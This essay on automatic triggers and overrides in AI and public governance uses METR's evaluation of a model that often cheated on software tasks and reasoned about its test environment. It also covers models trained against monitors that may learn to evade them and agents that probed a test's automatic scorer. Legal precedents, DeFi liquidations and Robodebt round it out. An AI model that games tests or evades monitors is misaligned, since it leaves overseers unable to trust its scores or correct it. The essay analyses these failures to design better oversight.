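Audits deter misreporting on the same condition as the fines in the Cournot experiment, that the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If *B* is the cost of the restriction that the developer avoids, *q* the probability that auditors catch it and *F* the penalty, then deterrence requires

*qF* > *B*, or *F* > *B*/*q*

For a restriction that costs $10 million and a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $50 million. The necessary penalty falls quickly as detection improves:

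| Chance of getting caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million |
| 20% | $50 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |

The calculation assumes that a developer that gets caught pays the penalty but still avoids the restriction. If the restriction also applies, at full cost, a penalty above $40 million is enough. False accusations raise the required penalty because they make honesty less attractive. If auditors wrongly accuse 2 per cent of honest developers, the threshold rises from $50 million to about $56 million.

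The 20 per cent chance of detection is the least certain figure, because nobody can count the false reports that auditors miss. If the real chance of detection were 5 per cent, a $50 million penalty would cost a dishonest developer $2.5 million on average, and lying would save it $7.5 million. Behn and colleagues conclude from the German banks that sophisticated rules may have undesired effects when strategic misbehaviour is hard to detect.

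The required penalty also grows with the cost of the restriction. If a restriction delayed a model at a cost of $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion, which a small developer couldn't pay. Raising the chance of detection is therefore usually more worthwhile than raising the penalty.

### Three scores for one model

Even an honest evaluator has to make choices that change the result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

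The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate of the time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
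| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if the evaluator drops the four attempts. Dropping such attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite take 16 hours or more.

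Suppose a regulator pauses any model with a time horizon above 20 hours. The threshold has some basis, since METR wrote in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that a time horizon below 20 hours was still short of what it thought necessary for catastrophic risk from the threats it was studying. For that model, the choice of how to count cheating would have made no difference, because its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes with cheating as success. By June the choice could have decided the outcome, since GPT-5.6 Sol would continue under the standard method and pause under either of the others, although its behaviour was the same in all three.

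METR's standard method makes sense as a measure of what a model can do within the rules. But if it were used as a safety trigger, a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly would get a lower time horizon, and so a looser restriction, than one that solved them. A regulator could avoid this by setting a separate limit on the rate of cheating. It should also decide before testing how to count cheating, while nobody knows which models the choice will favour.

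METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and had not reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a reasonable way to deal with an unreliable measurement, but it required judgement, whereas an automatic trigger would have acted on whichever number it received.

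### Officials who control the definition

An official can get a particular result without falsifying any data by choosing the method of counting. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ units of computing has a reach of 0.2. If the standard table scores its type of agent at 0.7 for autonomy, its ECAR is 4.2 × 10²⁵. Raising that score to 0.85 increases the ECAR to 5.1 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. A small change like this would be a discreet way for a government coordinator to retaliate against laboratories that had fallen out of political favour, a risk Mehta warns about.

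It is often hard to tell whether a change of definition is a correction or a favour. *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that American banking regulators have abandoned the output floor they had fought to include in the international rules. It quotes two Federal Reserve governors who described the same policy differently. Michael Barr criticised the American rule's "downward deviations", while Michelle Bowman rejected "blind adherence" to global standards.

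Recording the changes at least makes them visible. Kaptein and colleagues recommend logging which version of a policy was in force at each step, so that someone can reproduce the decision later. A regulator could also publish results under both the old and new definitions for the first few months after a change. If the new definition moved only one company to a different tier, the regulator would have to explain why.

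### Systems that respond to their scores

A monitored system can also affect its own measurement, because AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. This doesn't prove that the reasoning made the model behave better, but a good score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model recognised the test.

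Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 1,000 sessions and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these, so it reports 18. The developer then trains the model until the monitor reports about two. The developer cannot tell from these reports whether the model now misbehaves in only about two sessions or still misbehaves in 20, in ways that the monitor catches only a tenth of the time.

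METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so overt, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR would be more worried about catastrophic misalignment if later models showed far fewer bad signs, because they might have learned to evade detection. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

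A response ladder can create the same pressure through its release rule. Suppose a monitor catches a bad version of a model 90 per cent of the time, and the developer may restore the model's tools as soon as one version passes. If the developer tries 20 versions, all equally bad, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The developer may sincerely believe it has fixed the problem. The regulator could limit the number of attempts, or retest the successful version with a monitor that was not used to select it.

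Agents may also try to learn how the measuring software works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. They wanted a passing score and didn't know exactly how the scorer would judge them. An agent whose access to tools depends on a divergence score could have a similar reason to investigate the monitor, which is a good argument for keeping the monitor where the agent can't access it.

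Many designs don't account for this. Kaptein and colleagues say their framework assumes that agents are not modelling the governance layer and planning around it. They considered this assumption reasonable in March 2026, because agents had no lasting model of themselves across tasks and no incentive to evade the rules, but they also called it fragile. They wrote that it would fail for an agent with long-term memory, access to its own scores and a goal that conflicted with the rules. The July agents were trying to get past a test's scorer, not a company's compliance software, but they had the conflicting goal, and their shared message board gave them a kind of memory. The assumption therefore already looks unsafe for some agents.

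Kaptein and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's likely next steps before allowing the current one, to catch a plan whose steps all stay below the threshold. The simulation would need a model of the agent, which would bring back some of the unpredictability that fixed policies are supposed to remove.

### Outsiders and automatic loans

An outsider can exploit an automatic response without access to the system it restricts, as happened with the falsified sensor data in the drone scenario. Automated lending platforms provide real examples. On these platforms, a blockchain program lends digital currency to anyone who deposits collateral worth more than the loan. The program reads the collateral's value from a price feed and sells the collateral if its value falls too far. The thresholds are public, and no person has to approve the loan or the sale.

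In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, withdrew about $110 million from one such platform, Mango Markets. He opened two accounts with about $5 million in each. He used the first account to sell contracts to the second on about 480 million units of MNGO, the platform's own token, at about 4 cents per unit. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the platform's prices. Little MNGO was normally traded, so his purchases pushed the price as high as 91 cents within an hour.

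The account that had bought the contracts now showed a gain of over $400 million, and the other showed an equal loss. The platform assessed each account separately, so Eisenberg was able to borrow against the gain, withdraw other currencies and leave the loss behind. He maintained that his actions were legal. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but a judge threw out the convictions in 2025.

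Eisenberg manipulated the price to loosen a limit, while an outsider attacking an AI company would usually want to tighten one. The same method can do either, since somebody who could push a token's price down could force the program to sell other people's collateral. An attacker gains if changing the measurement costs less than the response is worth to them. For example, a competitor would spend almost nothing if it could get a company's customer-service agent suspended for a week by sending it a few hundred strange requests.

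Losses can also occur when the measurement is correct. On 12 March 2020, as markets fell around the world, the currency ether lost over 40 per cent of its value in a day. MakerDAO, a lending platform that accepted ether as collateral, began to auction the collateral of borrowers whose holdings had fallen below the required 150 per cent of their loan. The Ethereum network was so congested that many automated bidders couldn't submit their bids, and some of those that could won collateral with bids of zero.

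Suppose a borrower had pledged ether worth $149 and owed $100 plus a 13 per cent penalty. In a normal auction, buyers would have covered the $113 and the borrower would have got the remaining $36 back. If someone won the ether with a bid of zero, the borrower lost the $36 and MakerDAO never recovered its $100. Bidders took more than $8 million of ether this way, and MakerDAO had to sell new tokens to cover a shortfall of several million dollars.

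This happened without anyone falsifying a price. Ether really had fallen and the trigger fired as intended, but its designers had assumed that there would always be competing bidders. MakerDAO later lengthened the auctions from minutes to hours so that more bidders could take part. A response ladder for AI agents could fail in the same way. If a faulty software update lowered the scores of a hundred invoice agents at once, the ladder would pass all their payments to the same few staff, who could cover for one suspended agent but not a hundred. More accurate scores would not help the staff, so the designer has to test the measurement and also whether the response works under load.

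### What each defence costs

Using several independent measurements makes manipulation harder, but how they are combined determines for whom. Suppose three monitors make unrelated errors, and each catches 90 per cent of real problems and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time.

| Response starts when | Real problems caught | False alarms | Monitors an outsider must fool to start it | Monitors a developer must fool to prevent it |
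|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor fires | 99.9% | 3% | 1 | 3 |
| Two fire | 97.2% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| All three fire | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 3 | 1 |

A company that mainly fears sabotage by competitors should require monitors to agree before a response starts, while a regulator that mainly fears concealment should let any one monitor start at least a mild response. If both threats are plausible, requiring two monitors to agree is a sensible compromise. None of these rules helps if the monitors share a source, as Mango's price feeds did when one trader could move prices on all the exchanges behind them.

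Delays make brief manipulation less useful. If a token trades at 4 cents for 40 minutes of an hour and at 91 cents for the other 20, its average price for the hour is 33 cents, still eight times too high, but its median is 4 cents. But the median also ignores the first half-hour of a real change. MakerDAO delays its prices by an hour for a similar reason, so in a crash it acts on old prices. A delay suits a slow harm, such as a gradual change in an agent's work, but not a fast one, such as the theft of passwords.

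Random audits address manipulation by developers. An auditor who examines a quarter of all reports and spots 80 per cent of the false ones among them catches 20 per cent of misreporting overall, which is the figure used in the deterrence calculation. But serious audits are expensive. For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Ten such audits a year would cost $4 million in credits alone. The team had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

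The auditor must also be free to publish bad news. OpenAI could remove non-public information from that report, though METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it was aware developers might stop inviting outsiders if the experience went badly for them. In June it warned that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol should not be mistaken for robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. The audit rights Mehta proposes would be stronger than these invitations because a developer could not withdraw them after an unwelcome result.

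Hidden tests are harder for developers and models to prepare for, but they conflict with the principle that people should know the rules that apply to them. They also don't provide the kind of feedback that may have helped in the Cournot experiment, and a developer that fails a hidden test can't check whether it was fair.

It is probably best to publish the prohibited conduct, the thresholds and the penalties, but keep the test questions and their timing secret. An independent reviewer could examine a disputed test in confidence. The regulator could publish each test after retiring it, so that others could look for mistakes, but would then have to write a replacement. Replacing a short question takes little work, but the most capable models have to be tested on tasks that take a skilled person several days, and those take much more work to replace.

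## Delegated authority and the power to override

A regulator that keeps its test questions secret also chooses them in private. If software then acts on the answers, it can be unclear who decided. When software takes away the invoice agent's payment tools, three people can each plausibly claim that somebody else decided: the director who set the threshold, the analyst whose classification took the score below it, and the duty officer who didn't step in.

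### Laws that wait for a fact

In the United States only Congress may make federal laws, but it can pass a law that takes effect when an official finds that a specified event has happened. Lawyers call this contingent legislation. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. It required the President to end this exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he considered unequal and unreasonable, and it listed the duties that would then apply. Importers objected that this gave him the power to make law. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that the President only had to declare that Congress's condition had been met.

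His task was less mechanical than that suggests, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a foreign duty is unreasonable. A later tariff gave the President more room, letting him raise or lower a duty by up to half to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. The Court accepted this too, in *J.W. Hampton* (1928), because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under this test, which still applies, Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the official's authority, with more guidance for greater powers. The test is lenient. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935.

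The case behind that comment concerned a formula for charging telephone companies. American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue from interstate services, and each company pays that share of its own interstate revenue. At the rate for early 2022, 25.2 per cent, a company that expected $10 million in interstate revenue owed $2.52 million. Congress set no rate or maximum. It required contributions "sufficient" to pay for services that meet certain conditions, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) six of the nine justices held that this gave the FCC enough guidance.

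Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, wanted Congress to set the rate. He noted that it had risen from under 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent without any change to the statute. Falling telephone revenue explains part of the rise, but the fund's spending had also nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation. The majority replied that a number may not limit an agency, since a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would leave it free to do as it liked. A response ladder's threshold is just as weak a limit on an official who can also choose what the score counts.

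The justices also considered who may do the measuring. A private non-profit company projects the fund's costs and adds up the revenue estimates. The FCC reviews these figures, then sets and publishes the rate, which counts as approved unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. The challengers called the review a rubber stamp. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it didn't matter how often the FCC changed the figures, because they could not take effect without the FCC's agreement. The majority contrasted two older cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, and in 1940 it approved one that let producers propose prices to a government agency.

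By this reasoning, an American regulator could probably let a private laboratory calculate divergence scores for AI systems if officials reviewed the scores and could change them. A law that gave the laboratory's scores immediate effect would be harder to defend, especially if a competitor owned the laboratory. But an official who approved 500 scores in an afternoon might well satisfy the legal test without catching any errors. These limits apply only to government power, so a company doesn't need an intelligible principle from Congress to shut down its own agent.

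### Who did the sums for the budget cuts

In 1985 Congress tried to force itself to balance the budget. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, named after three senators, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, automatic cuts called a sequester would close the gap. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, with some exempt. The procedure had five steps:

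1. The President's budget office and Congress's budget office separately estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts to each programme.
2. Their directors sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who heads the agency that audits federal spending for Congress.
3. He reviewed it and sent his own figures to the President.
4. The President had to order exactly those cuts.
5. Congress had a limited time to pass other savings. If it didn't, the cuts took effect.

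Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the act, sued within hours of its signing. The trial court found the delegation itself lawful because Congress had given enough guidance. The problem was that the act relied on the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove for reasons as broad as inefficiency. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove in this way may not execute the laws.

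The act's defenders had argued that the Comptroller General's duties were "ministerial and mechanical". The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because he had to judge the facts and interpret the act to decide which calculations it required. The President could not alter his figures. When a response follows automatically from a number, the person who produces the number has much of the power, so it matters who can dismiss that person. The Court was concerned with the separation of powers, which doesn't apply inside a company. But a safety team that measures its employer's models is in a similar position to the Comptroller General, because its figures would restrict the people who can dismiss it.

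Congress had expected a challenge and written a fallback into the act. Under the fallback, a joint committee would put the two budget offices' report to both houses, which had to vote on it without amendments. The cuts were no longer automatic and now depended on an ordinary vote that legislators could lose or avoid. Congress confirmed the cuts already made for 1986, worth $11.7 billion. In 1987 it made the process automatic again by giving the final say to the President's budget office. The House had originally wanted the Comptroller General involved because it thought the President's budget office favoured him.

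The 1987 law also raised the targets. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Budget year | Maximum deficit, 1985 act | Maximum deficit, 1987 act | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The cuts depended on a forecast made around the start of the budget year, and no further cuts followed if the deficit later turned out larger. An administration that wanted to avoid cuts could assume faster growth or move a payment into another year. In 1990 the deficit was more than twice the target, partly because of a recession and the rescue of failed savings banks. That year Congress switched to relying mainly on spending caps and a requirement to pay for new benefits and tax cuts. Legislators control these directly, whereas a deficit also depends on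 the economy. A regulator could likewise penalise AI developers for things they control, such as skipping a required test.

### The 2013 sequester

In 2011 Congress gave a committee of twelve legislators a few months to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013, again divided between defence and other programmes. Congress made the cuts crude so that both parties would prefer a deal. The committee still failed to agree, and after a two-month postponement, about $85 billion of cuts for that year began on 1 March 2013.

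There was no deal, so nobody could dispute that the condition had been met. Congress exercised its discretion afterwards. In April the aviation authority put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Within a week both houses had voted to let the authority use up to $253 million from other funds to bring them back. Congress gave no similar relief to Head Start, which provides early education for poor children, and about 57,000 children lost their places. In December Congress raised the spending caps for the next two years by about $63 billion, and later deals raised them for every remaining year until they expired in 2021.

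Relief went first to people whose inconvenience was visible. The same could easily happen with AI agents if a duty officer restores the agent that serves the largest customer and leaves the others restricted. A company could check for this by recording who asked for each override as well as who granted it.

### Reversing the default vote

Governments in the European Union also have deficit limits, and they were once free to let each other off. In November 2003 their finance ministers declined to take the next steps against France and Germany that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had recommended. In 2011 the EU reversed the vote on fines for countries that use the euro. A fine that the Commission recommends, normally 0.2 per cent of national income, now stands unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days. This majority needs 55 per cent of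 those countries, with 65 per cent of their population. Considering population alone, the reversal has this effect:

| Population of countries in favour of the fine | Ordinary vote | Reversed vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No fine | No fine |
| 40% | No fine | Fine |
| 60% | No fine | Fine |
| 80% | Fine | Fine |

Spain and Portugal tested the rule in 2016. Spain's deficit for 2015 was 5.1 per cent of national income, against a target of 4.2, and Portugal's was 4.4 per cent, above the limit of 3. In July the ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action, which led to a recommendation from the Commission on fines. Full fines would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but the rules let a country ask for a lower fine, and the Commission recommended zero for both. The ministers accepted this in August. The reversed vote had made it hard for ministers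 to reject the Commission's recommendation, but the Commission didn't want to fine either country.

The Commission may have been right to be lenient, because both countries were recovering from deep recessions and a fine would have increased their deficits. But its reasons were not always as good. A journalist asked its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, that May why the Commission had been lenient with France, and he answered "because it is France". In 2024 the EU reduced the fine to at most 0.05 per cent of national income every six months, and the Commission may find a fine of that size easier to recommend.

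The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reversed the usual vote on restoring United Nations sanctions. Sanctions are normally hard to restore once the Security Council has lifted them, because any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution. Under the agreement's "snapback" procedure, any participating country could notify the council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

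The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the agreement. Most of the council objected that the United States no longer took part, and the council didn't act on the notice. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of fifteen votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also got four a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

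Russia and China called the notice invalid, arguing that the three countries had not followed the agreement's procedure for disputes and had broken their own commitments to Iran. In October they joined Iran in declaring that the underlying UN resolution had expired on schedule. Snapback had restored the sanctions without the consent of two permanent members, but it could not make them enforce sanctions they didn't recognise. An automatic pause on AI training would have the same weakness if several governments had to enforce it.

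### Where the discretion goes

These precedents only partly support critics' frequent claim that automatic rules merely move discretion to the step before the trigger.

| Rule | Condition | Where people still had a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff Act of 1890 | Unreasonable foreign duties | Before: the President's finding |
| Gramm–Rudman–Hollings | Forecast deficit above the maximum | Before: the forecast. Later: the targets |
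| 2013 sequester | No deal on savings | After: exemptions and higher caps |
| EU deficit fines | A recommendation from the Commission | Before: what to recommend |
| UN snapback | Notice of a serious breach by Iran | Before: whether to give notice. After: whether to enforce |
| US trading halts | A 7% fall in share prices | Almost nowhere, until the exchanges revise the threshold |

When the condition required judgement, people used their discretion in deciding whether it had been met. When the condition was obvious, as in 2013, people who disliked the result sought exemptions. Trading halts left little room for either, probably because they are short and do little harm. Six cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest where problems may arise. If the trigger is a divergence score, developers will probably pressure whoever measures it. If the trigger is an agent reaching the internet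 from a sealed environment, the measurement is hard to dispute, so they will pressure whoever can lift the restriction.

### How much AI designs delegate

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* leaves deployment decisions to people, although it criticises existing governance for observing AI systems without controlling them. Its readiness states, which run from "Deployable" to "Blocked Deployment", and its escalation levels only inform those decisions. Khalid Alsayed writes that they support interpretation rather than "deterministic deployment automation". A system in the "Blocked Deployment" state therefore keeps running until a person stops it.

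The framework's assurance score combines four measurements, each from 0 to 1, where lower is better:

score = α(1 − *D*) + β(1 − *P*) + γ(1 − *N*) + δ(1 − *T*)

*D* measures how much fairness tests disagree with each other. *P* is the largest gap between demographic groups in false positives, and *N* is the largest gap in false negatives. *T* measures how much the disagreement between tests changes when the operator adjusts the system's decision threshold. The four weights add up to 1. Alsayed applied the score to a facial recognition model and to two attempts to make it fairer.

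| Version | *D* | *P* | *N* | *T* | Score with equal weights | Published score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.304 | 0.694 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Escalated Governance |
| Balanced training batches | 0.41 | 0.206 | 0.424 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Focal loss, which stresses hard examples | 0.62 | 0.304 | 0.701 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Reassessment Required |

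No single set of weights produces all three published scores. Alsayed chose the weights by judgement, and the choice matters a great deal, since the original model would score 0.70 with all the weight on *P* and 0.31 with all of it on *N*. The paper also gives no rule for turning a score into a state. Leaving that decision to people is sensible when the score is this uncertain, but an organisation that adopted the framework would have to choose who makes it.

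*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a trigger that starts a law instead of restricting a particular system. The paper argues that AI will make it much cheaper to comply with regulation. Congress could therefore pass a law now that takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work, an arrangement the paper calls an automatability trigger. Its example is a bill that fines people for the unauthorised export of AI models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The bill would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce determined, "in their reasonable discretion", that an automated test existed that

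- could tell whether the bill covered a given model, with false positives and false negatives of at most 1 per cent each,
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every affected firm on fair terms, and
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

This is the kind of contingent legislation the Court upheld in 1892, and its condition is clearer than "unreasonable" duties. But even with low error rates, most flags could be wrong. If firms tested 1,000 models and the bill covered five of them, the test would find nearly all five and wrongly flag about ten others.

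A bigger problem is that the bill never takes effect if the Secretary makes no finding, and the sample clause sets no deadline for one. A seller could also keep the bill from taking effect by charging $10,001. The paper warns that dangerous abilities may arrive before the software that makes compliance cheap. Congress could reduce this risk by having the bill take effect on a fixed date unless the Secretary found that compliance was still too expensive. The sample clause also checks the price only once, before the law starts, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that firms' compliance costs would always stay below the chosen limit. Keeping them below it would require a release rule that suspended the law if the price rose above the limit.

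The designs differ most in what happens when everyone stays silent:

| Design | Who or what finds the fact | Result if no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-assurance framework | Evaluators, using weights they choose | Nothing changes |
| Automatability trigger | Secretary of Commerce | The law never starts |
| MEWRS, sector-wide buffer | A government coordinator, guided by a public index | The buffer stays where it is |
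| Sahoo's drone ladder | Monitoring software | The drones lose irreversible actions |
| RiskGate | Monitoring software | The action stays blocked |
| Governance graph | Software with fixed thresholds | The firm pays the fine |

Designs for governments leave the decision with officials, while designs for controlling running agents let software impose the first restrictions. This division is reasonable because an agent can do harm in minutes, and a law rarely has to take effect that quickly. The governance graph from the Cournot experiment also has something like an intelligible principle, since its software can apply only the penalties listed in a public file.

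### How hard an override should be

Overrides need to be easy enough to correct mistakes but hard enough that the rule still has an effect. A rule is easiest to override when the body that made it can repeal it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

The right balance depends on how well the people in charge can recognise a false alarm. In the earlier example, a company's monitor raised 109 alarms in 10,000 sessions, about 100 of them false. Suppose each alarm restricts an agent, and the duty officer lifts 90 per cent of the mistaken restrictions but also 10 per cent of the justified ones. The officer then frees about 90 well-behaved agents and about one that has diverged. This is worthwhile unless freeing a diverging agent does more than about 95 times as much harm as restricting a good one. The officer should probably have the power to lift restrictions on an agent that pays invoices,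 but it would be better to require several people to agree before freeing one that could release a pathogen's design.

Requiring a supermajority makes an override harder. Suppose nine people vote independently on whether to lift a restriction. Each has a 70 per cent chance of voting to lift a mistaken restriction and a 20 per cent chance of voting to lift a justified one, rising to 50 per cent if the company is pressing to get its agent back.

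| Votes needed | Mistaken restrictions lifted | Justified restrictions lifted | Justified restrictions lifted under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 2% | 50% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.03% | 9% |
| 8 of 9 | 20% | Almost none | 2% |

A simple majority works well when voters are not under pressure, and the main effect of a stricter rule is then to keep mistaken restrictions in place. But a simple majority lifts half of the justified restrictions when voters are under pressure, so a supermajority is most useful where they depend on the company. It would be better to choose voters who don't. Voters who share the same information will make the same mistakes, so these figures overstate how reliable a real board would be.

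Time limits are useful both on the period for objecting and on the override itself. The ten days for rejecting an EU fine and the FCC's 14 days for changing a rate stop an objection from dragging on. If the duty officer's override restores an agent's tools for only 72 hours unless someone renews it, one bad decision does less damage. But someone must be available to renew it, or a blameless agent will lose its tools again over a weekend.

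Written reasons make overrides easier to check. The 1985 budget act required the Comptroller General to explain fully any differences between his figures and those he had received. A company could require a written explanation from anyone who changes a score or lifts a restriction. Writing one takes a few minutes, and an auditor reading them could notice, for example, that the same officer had written "known issue" 40 times in a month.

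An expiry date can force a decision at a time nobody would otherwise have chosen. The UN resolution on Iran was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ending the option of snapback. The three European governments gave notice seven weeks earlier, when further delay would soon have made snapback impossible. An AI regulator whose power to restrict a model was about to lapse might likewise use it on weak evidence rather than lose it.

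### A coordinator that abuses its power

Most of these safeguards are meant to protect against a person with the override being too lenient. Mehta also considers the opposite danger, that the government coordinator at the centre of MEWRS might misuse its authority over AI developers. The coordinator could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, press them to cooperate with intelligence services, or order them to build hidden access into their models. Mehta thinks the risk is real because American policy has changed sharply from one administration to the next. Developers might agree to a reporting system under one administration, and the next might make it compulsory and use it for something else.

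The proposal has five safeguards:

- The law would limit what the coordinator may use the reports for, with penalties for other uses.
- Reports would cover capabilities and security but leave out the models themselves, users' data and sensitive commercial details.
- An oversight board with seats for developers and civil society would publish reports on how the coordinator used its access to data.
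- Courts could review escalation decisions and the designation of a company as systemically important, which brings the strictest requirements.
- The coordinator's powers would expire unless the legislature renewed them.

Limiting the data is probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because a hostile government can't misuse a model it never received. Limits on use are weaker, since a government that wanted to break them would also have influence over the prosecutors who enforce them. The board's developer seats could protect companies from retaliation, but they could also help companies avoid restrictions they deserve. Mehta says the safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it.

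Court review would be slow. The challenge to the 1985 budget act took almost seven months to reach a final ruling, even though the act sent appeals straight to the Supreme Court and the Court expedited the case. In that time a developer could lose its lead, or a dangerous model could spread. MEWRS doesn't specify whether a restriction would stay in force during the case. It would make sense to keep restrictions on a model's network access and tools in force, since a court can lift them later, but to delay publishing the developer's confidential information, which a court can't undo.

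The expiry date makes a government justify the coordinator's powers again, but it also lets opponents of the whole system end it simply by blocking a vote. If the powers lapsed during a deadlock, the limits on a dangerous model might lapse with them. The law could instead end the coordinator's power to demand new reports when the expiry date arrives, but keep existing restrictions in force for, say, another six months while a court or another agency reviewed each one.

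## Who answers for an automatic decision

A court reviewing a restriction needs someone to explain it, but if software imposed the restriction, nobody considered the case beforehand. Accountability for a decision involves four duties. Suppose a false alarm causes the software to remove the invoice agent's payment tools, and a supplier goes unpaid for three weeks.

| Duty | What the company owes the supplier | How it can fail |
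|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | An explanation of why the payment stopped | Staff know that a score fell below 0.6, but not why that justified stopping this payment |
| Be open to challenge | A person who can hear the complaint and reverse the decision | The person who answers the phone can see the restriction but can't lift it |
| Correct and compensate | The payment, and any losses the delay caused | Staff pay this supplier but don't look for others with the same problem |
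| Change the rule | A better measurement or threshold | Staff close each complaint separately, and nobody counts them |

Two welfare systems failed in all four duties. Both treated people's income as if they had earned it evenly over time, and both kept running after there was good evidence that the results were wrong.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. Software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. As Austaxpolicy explains, this assumed that people earned a steady income all year. Many recipients didn't, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

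Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 that fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

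Staff used to check many such discrepancies with employers before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the recipient got a letter and had to explain the discrepancy herself. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the software used the average. This moved the burden of proof from the government to the recipient. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

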